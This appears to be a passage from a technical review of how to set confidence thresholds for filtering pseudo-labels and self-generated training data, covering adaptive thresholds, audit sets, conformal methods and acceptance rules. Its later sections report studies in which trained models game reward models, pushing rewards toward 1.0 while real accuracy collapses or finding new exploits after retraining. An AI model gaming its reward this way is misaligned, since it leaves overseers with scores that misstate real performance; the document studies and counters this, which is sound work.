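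Some of the benefit attributed to a moving threshold comes from abandoning the hard cut-off. In Zhu and colleagues' 800-epoch runs on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, SPF lowered the error rate from 60.6% to 47.2%. Using the raw confidence as the weight, with no threshold or mixture model, achieved most of that reduction, lowering the error rate to 49.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of FreeMatch separately, on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels:

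| Rule | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 7.47% |
| AdaMatch's relative threshold | 6.09% |
| FreeMatch's running average, same for all classes | 6.06% |
| Fixed at 0.95, with FreeMatch's scaling for each class | 5.13% |
| FreeMatch's running average and class scaling | 4.92% |
| Fixed share of each class | 16.65% |

Scaling the threshold by class gained 2.3 points without the running average, and adding the running average gained only another 0.2. On this task, adjusting the threshold for each class helped more than tracking the overall rise in confidence.

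### When a fixed threshold is good enough

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *MTSSL* that the exact threshold matters less than this line of work assumes. A low threshold adds wrong labels and a high one discards correct labels, so two very different thresholds can distort the training loss by the same amount. In their experiments with FixMatch and FreeMatch, accuracy curves sometimes overlapped completely even though the thresholds were far apart.

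They also tried to learn the threshold by gradient descent along with the classifier's weights. The threshold rose above 1, where every image is rejected, because an empty set of pseudo-labels has a loss of zero. To prevent this, they had to keep the threshold below 1 and penalize values close to 1. The resulting method beat their baseline by 2.64 points on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, and by 1.51 points on CIFAR-100. These gains seem to conflict with the claim that the threshold hardly matters.

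*Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) reports that FixMatch's threshold can substantially affect performance, and chooses 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 for each task by validation accuracy.

The number of labels may explain much of this disagreement. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 6.4% for thresholds from 0.25 to 0.99. With 40 labels, Wang and colleagues measured error rates of 7.5% at a threshold of 0.95 and 16.3% at 0.50. A fixed threshold is therefore often good enough if it is high or labels are plentiful.

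Adaptive thresholds can also make results worse. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Wang and colleagues found that a low threshold early in training hurt FreeMatch, so they kept it between 0.90 and 0.95, which means their good results there come from a nearly fixed threshold. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) compared FixMatch with FlexMatch, which adapts its threshold to each class, on classifying gender in photographs of faces. On severely biased datasets, FlexMatch did worse than both FixMatch and the baseline model.

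### What the rules cannot detect

A rule that accepts a fixed share of candidates, such as best-of-K, accepts some even when all of them are bad. It also discards good candidates when most are good. If 90 of 100 candidates are good, a top-30% rule discards at least 60 good ones.

In the Gaussian example, keeping a fixed share of items discards many correct labels when the model improves. When the class means move from ±1 to ±1.5 at β = 2, a fixed threshold of 0.95 accepts 513 of 1,000 items, of which one or two are wrong. Keeping the top 32.5% accepts only 325, losing 187 correct labels to avoid about one error. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the 16.65% error rate in their comparison, which is that the share worth accepting changes during training.

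A threshold based on average confidence can rise as the model improves, but it also rises when the model only becomes more confident. For example, suppose two classifiers both have an average confidence of 0.966. One is calibrated and labels 96.6% of the pool correctly, while the other, from the β = 10 row, labels 84.1% correctly. FreeMatch's running average gives both the same threshold, and their acceptance rates of 82% and 84% are too similar to reveal which one is overconfident. The accepted error rate is 0.4% for the calibrated classifier and 10.8% for the overconfident one.

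Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule still depends on the model's own predictions. *ThreshGuide* (2026) criticises FreeMatch and SoftMatch for the same dependence. Its method for outlining organs in abdominal scans uses labelled scans to guide the thresholds.

Moving the threshold also can't correct the scorer's ranking. If a cat mislabelled as a dog scores 0.98 and a real dog scores 0.90, no single threshold for dogs accepts the real one and rejects the cat. Class scaling only changes how images with different labels compare. Dash uses a different score, the loss, but Zhu and colleagues found that confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones better than the loss did.

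Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student*, give an example of a scorer that gets worse while its threshold adapts. They trained FreeMatch on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class. When they altered the training images very strongly instead of moderately, pseudo-label accuracy fell from 77.92% to 75.25%, and the model's accuracy fell from 78.46% to 76.27%.

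They then repeated the training with very strong alterations, but used pseudo-labels recorded during the moderate run. Accuracy rose to 78.80%, the best of the four runs. The network could evidently learn from the harder images. The damage came from letting it label those images while it was learning from them, and FreeMatch's moving threshold had not prevented that damage.

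## Thresholds set against outside labels

Keeping the error rate among accepted items steady requires labels from outside the training loop. These can come from an audit set, a collection of items with trusted labels that is kept out of training. After each round, the new scorer rates every item in the set, and the labels show how many of the items above any given threshold are wrong.

### Moving the threshold to hold an error rate

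Suppose a team wants no more than 5% of its accepted data to be wrong. After each update to the scorer, the team rescores the audit set and sets τ to the lowest score that keeps the error rate among accepted audit items at or below 5%. The team only has to label the audit set once, because each new scorer can rate the same items. AlphaGo Zero reset its resignation threshold in a similar way, using the results of finished games as labels.

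The table applies this rule to the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, assuming an audit set large enough to have no sampling error.

| β | Threshold for 5% errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.860 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.974 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 57% |

The threshold changes a lot, but the filter accepts the same items in every row. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, the acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to 85.8%. The rule does accept more items when the classifier really improves. If the class means move from ±1 to ±1.5, about 96% of the pool can pass before the error rate reaches 5%.

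The 5% error rate is an average over all accepted items, and about 14% of the items at the threshold are wrong. A team that wants every accepted item to have at least a 95% chance of being correct has to check the items near the threshold separately, which takes more labels.

### Sampling error

If 10 of 200 accepted audit items are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the true rate could be nearly double a 5% target. With 100 errors among 2,000 items, the interval narrows to between 4.1% and 6.0%. A cautious team could require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, but with 200 accepted items that allows only three errors.

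These counts include only the audit items that pass the threshold. At an acceptance rate of 57%, a team needs about 350 labelled items to get 200 that pass. At 4%, roughly the rate inferred for the first round of instruction backtranslation, it needs 5,000.

Looking at the newly accepted items separately makes better use of the labels. Suppose that after an update the filter accepts the same 200 audit items plus 40 others, and the number of errors rises from 10 to 18. The overall error rate is now 7.5%, with an interval of 4.8% to 11.5%, which overlaps the old one. But 8 of the 40 new items are wrong, or 20%, and the lower end of the interval for that rate is above 10%, so the newly accepted data is clearly worse.

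### Temperature scaling

A team can also correct the scores and leave the threshold unchanged. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) defines temperature scaling as dividing a network's logits by a positive constant T, the temperature. Teams usually choose the T that minimises the classifier's loss on labelled data it has not trained on. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods they compared, and often the most effective.

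In the Gaussian example, dividing the classifier's log-odds by 5 turns β = 10 back into β = 2, where the scorer is calibrated. A threshold of 0.95 then accepts the same items as it did at β = 2.

Since T is a single number, all the audit items help estimate it, including those below the threshold. This makes the method suitable for small audit sets, provided one constant can describe the miscalibration. If a classifier is overconfident about cats and underconfident about ships, no single T corrects both. Some versions fit a constant for each class or a whole matrix, but *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a matrix can overfit when there are many classes, because calibration sets are usually small.

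Changing the temperature T never changes which class the classifier predicts, so it can't correct a cat misclassified as a dog. Fitting T also goes wrong on images that the classifier has memorised. If the classifier gets all of them right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit makes the scores even more confident.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Some systems receive labels one at a time and can adjust after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a rule for this. Their method predicts a set of plausible values, such as a range for tomorrow's stock volatility, and aims for the true value to fall outside the set only a share α of the time. The rule adjusts a working level αₜ after each result:

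αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 if not, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ gives wider sets. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

The guarantee makes no assumption about the data, and the scoring function can change at every step. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

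(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the same settings and a starting level of 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof uses the fact that if αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible value and can't miss, which pushes αₜ back up. If αₜ rises above one, the set is empty and always misses, which pushes it back down.

Part of Gibbs and Candès's argument applies to filters for training data, although they did not study them. Let errₜ be 1 if candidate t is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise, and update the threshold by τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(errₜ − α). If τ rises above 1, the filter rejects every candidate, so errₜ is 0 and τ falls. Over T candidates, the share that are both accepted and wrong is at most α + (1 + γ − τ₁)/(γT).

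This rule limits errors as a share of all candidates, not of the accepted ones. If α is 2% and the filter accepts 10% of candidates, up to a fifth of the accepted data could be wrong in the long run. The rule also needs a label for every accepted candidate, or for a random sample of candidates if the limit only has to hold for the sample. A step of 0.005 is too coarse for a classifier whose useful thresholds lie between 0.999 and 1. The original method avoids this by adjusting a quantile of recent scores instead of the score.

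*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream. A filter could accept almost no errors for nine rounds and far too many in the tenth. The 2021 paper's result for shorter periods assumes that nobody refits the model. The same researchers removed that assumption in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), so their later method better suits a scorer in training.

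### Labels that arrive late

Human grading can take days, and the scorer may be updated several times before the results arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies the rule when each result arrives a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of five steps, the result of step 1 affects step 6, the result of step 2 affects step 7, and so on. The rule therefore splits into five separate sequences, each learning from a fifth of the data. The limit on the long-run error grows in proportion to the delay. With the settings above and a delay of ten steps, the limit after 10,000 labels is about 18 points instead of 1.8.

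The effect of a delay also depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt use a ratio, r, which is the delay divided by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simplest simulation, the correlation between old and current errors is e⁻ʳ. This is 0.37 at r = 1 and 0.05 at r = 3, where late labels provide almost no information about current errors.

Late labels can also make a threshold overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that several predictions go out before the effect of an update becomes visible. If a filter has become too lenient, each late report of an error raises τ again, even after the first few increases have fixed the problem.

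A training loop can avoid part of the delay by using the current scorer to rate old items whose labels have just arrived. The scores are then up to date, although the items still come from an earlier round.

### Audit items unlike the current candidates

An audit set from round 1 measures the scorer only on round-1 candidates. In the EasyRL experiments, label accuracy rose on the full set of questions but fell on the newly selected ones, so an audit set drawn from the full set would have shown the filter improving.

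The remedy is to label some new candidates in every round, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing a tenth of its games to the end. Labelling only accepted candidates takes less work and measures the current error rate directly. But it gives no information about candidates below τ, so it can reveal a threshold that is too low but not one that is too high.

### Work that people cannot grade reliably

Some tasks have no trustworthy labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared rubric.

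Grading mistakes distort the measured error rate. If graders mislabel 10% of items at random and 5% of the accepted items are really wrong, the measured error rate will be 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Even a perfect filter would have a measured error rate of 10%, so a rule with a 5% target would keep raising τ until it accepted almost nothing. If graders and the scorer make the same mistakes, such as rating fluent but wrong answers as correct, the measured error rate can be too low, and the rule then lowers τ.

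### The winner's curse

A labelled set also becomes less trustworthy when a loop uses it repeatedly to make choices. Hu and Tang (2026) measured this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using loops where a language model rewrote its own instructions but no weights were trained. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small labelled set, which was the same every time. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out items.

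With 16 items in the small set, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap comes from selecting among noisy scores. One question out of 16 is worth 6 points, so the top-scoring version often ranks first by luck. In the runs where the researchers checked every candidate, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were real improvements on the current version.

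The result was even clearer with a newer model that started from good instructions. With 16 items, the gains reported in its loops were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results over whole runs.

The same bias affects a threshold chosen as the lowest value that shows 5% errors, because this choice favours values at which the audit items happen to look good. The bias should be smaller here, since a threshold is a single number while instructions can change in countless ways, but it grows if the team also uses the set to choose between models or prompts. Setting τ on one part of the labels and reporting the error rate on another solves this problem. Hu and Tang tested a set of 64 items that the loop never used for selection.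 It removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### TAME: an acceptance rule with guarantees

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse rules for deciding when a system should replace its current version with a revised one. TAME stands for tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. The rule divides the tasks into categories and accepts a revision if it passes two checks:

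1. Its average score exceeds the current version's by at least a margin.
2. Its score in every category is at least a reference score, the anchor, minus a tolerance η.

The anchor can be the current version's score, the first version's score or the best score so far. Comparing with the current version allows losses to add up. With a tolerance of 5 points, six accepted revisions could each lower the same category's score by 5 points, for a total loss of 30.

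Two guarantees hold with high probability, whatever method produces the revisions. If the margin is larger than the estimation error, every accepted revision raises the true average. If the anchor is the first version's score, no category falls more than η + 2ε below where it started, where ε is the largest estimation error. If the anchor is instead the best score so far, no category falls more than that amount below its best level.

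Each decision needs labelled items that the system has not seen. With n new items per category, K categories and m versions to score, all the estimates are within

ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / (2n))

of the true scores, except with probability δ. For six categories, two versions, 1,000 items per category and δ = 1%, ε is 6.2 points. A tolerance of 5 points then allows a true fall of up to 17.5. A team can reuse one set if the system learns only whether each revision passed, but the estimates become less certain. With 10,000 items per category, 50 decisions and at most 10 acceptances, ε is 5.1 points. Fresh sets of that size would give 2.4 points but require 50 times as many items.

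In simulations that met the theorems' conditions, none of 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. But with only 100 items per category, the rule accepted just one change in 18,000 runs. Hamm and Zhang also tested smaller margins, which the theorems don't cover, with a language model that edited its own prompt. Without the check on each category, 13 of 30 runs at some point used a prompt that had lost more than 20 points in a category. All 13 had recovered by the final prompt, so testing only at the end would have missed every loss. With the first or best score as the anchor, none of 30 runs had such a loss.

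TAME decides whether to replace a whole system, not which items enter a training set. Its guarantees also require a fixed evaluator, so they don't apply when the evaluator is the scorer being trained. They could apply to updates of the scorer itself, with its accuracy on labelled items as the score. If a category's labels are biased by a known amount, the limit on how far its score can fall grows by twice that amount. If the labels come from a language-model judge whose bias is unknown, the limit no longer holds.

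### A frozen scorer as the filter

Freezing the scorer keeps its scale constant without any labels, but it also stops the scorer from improving. CoVerRL's lower accuracy with an untrained verifier suggests that this hurts performance. A more serious danger is that the model being scored may learn to exploit the frozen scorer's mistakes.

In *Cooper* (2025), Hong, Yan and colleagues trained small language models on maths problems with rewards from a scoring model that compared each solution with a reference answer. With the scorer frozen, rewards jumped to nearly 1.0, and accuracy on the MATH500 test began to collapse after about 120 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 54.6% before training to 29.7% at the end. A filter with a frozen scorer and a fixed threshold would have accepted almost everything by then.

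With the scorer updated at every step, average rewards stayed around 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy rose to 58.1%. The scorer's own accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7%. Each update used one solution that a rule-based checker had marked correct and an altered version with a wrong answer, so the labels came from answer keys, not from the scorer. Using the checker directly as the reward gave 57.6%, so the trained scorer added little on problems with known answers.

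*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that a frozen reward model worked where it already captured the true reward, but that the system exploited the model elsewhere. Updating the reward model on every observed reward would have been no safer in those experiments, because the observed rewards included a bonus for the unwanted behaviour and the model would have learned to reward it too.

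### Retraining the scorer between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained a reward model in each of four rounds, using new preference labels for the latest language model's responses. A much larger reward model stood in for human graders. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed each round, with most of the improvement in the first three. Some exploitation of the retrained reward model remained after the fourth. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones.

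A fixed threshold loses its meaning when a reward model trained on pairs of responses is retrained. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 3 to every score would leave it unchanged. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same response very different scores, and a threshold filter would need a new τ after every retraining. Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing reward models.

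Retraining a reward model on new labels for its known mistakes may not stop another model from exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling and listed the habits that its reward model encouraged, such as opening replies with "Okay". They then retrained the reward model with about 15,000 added pairs that targeted these habits. When they trained the counselling model again, its reward kept rising while its score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell, as before. Most of the exploits it found were new. The reward model's accuracy on test data had barely changed after retraining, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so an audit on ordinary responses would not have revealed the weakness.

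Their own method keeps the reward model frozen and subtracts 0.5 points for each bad habit that a separate language model finds in a response. Late in training, the benchmark score averaged 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them. The list of habits grows during training, so the same response can lose more points later, and a fixed threshold would become stricter for any response with a listed habit.

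*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve by rewriting their own code, again without training weights. One evaluator stays frozen for a long stretch of the search, and a challenger can then replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of labelled examples. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, so it doesn't compare scores on different scales. Because of sampling error, the new evaluator could still be worse than the old one, by up to 4 points if each one's measured accuracy is within 2 points of its true accuracy.

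The results were mixed. With about the same amount of search, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the new system's writing agent, compared with 21.8% for one trained against a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from the new system. For mathematical proofs, the two approaches scored the same at first, and the new one scored higher only with a longer search.

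### A frozen scorer as a second reading

A team can also filter with the trained scorer and score the same candidates with a frozen copy of an earlier version. The copy's scores don't affect which data the model trains on, so training doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting the copy. The model may still learn to exploit it if both scorers have the same weaknesses.

Suppose the trained scorer accepts 600 of 1,000 new candidates and the frozen one accepts 300, all of them among the 600. The other 300 passed only because the scorer changed. Labels would be most useful for these 300, since the frozen scores can't show whether the change was an improvement. If graders check 100 of them and find 4 wrong, the old scorer was probably too strict. If they find 40 wrong, the acceptance rate is inflated and τ should go up.
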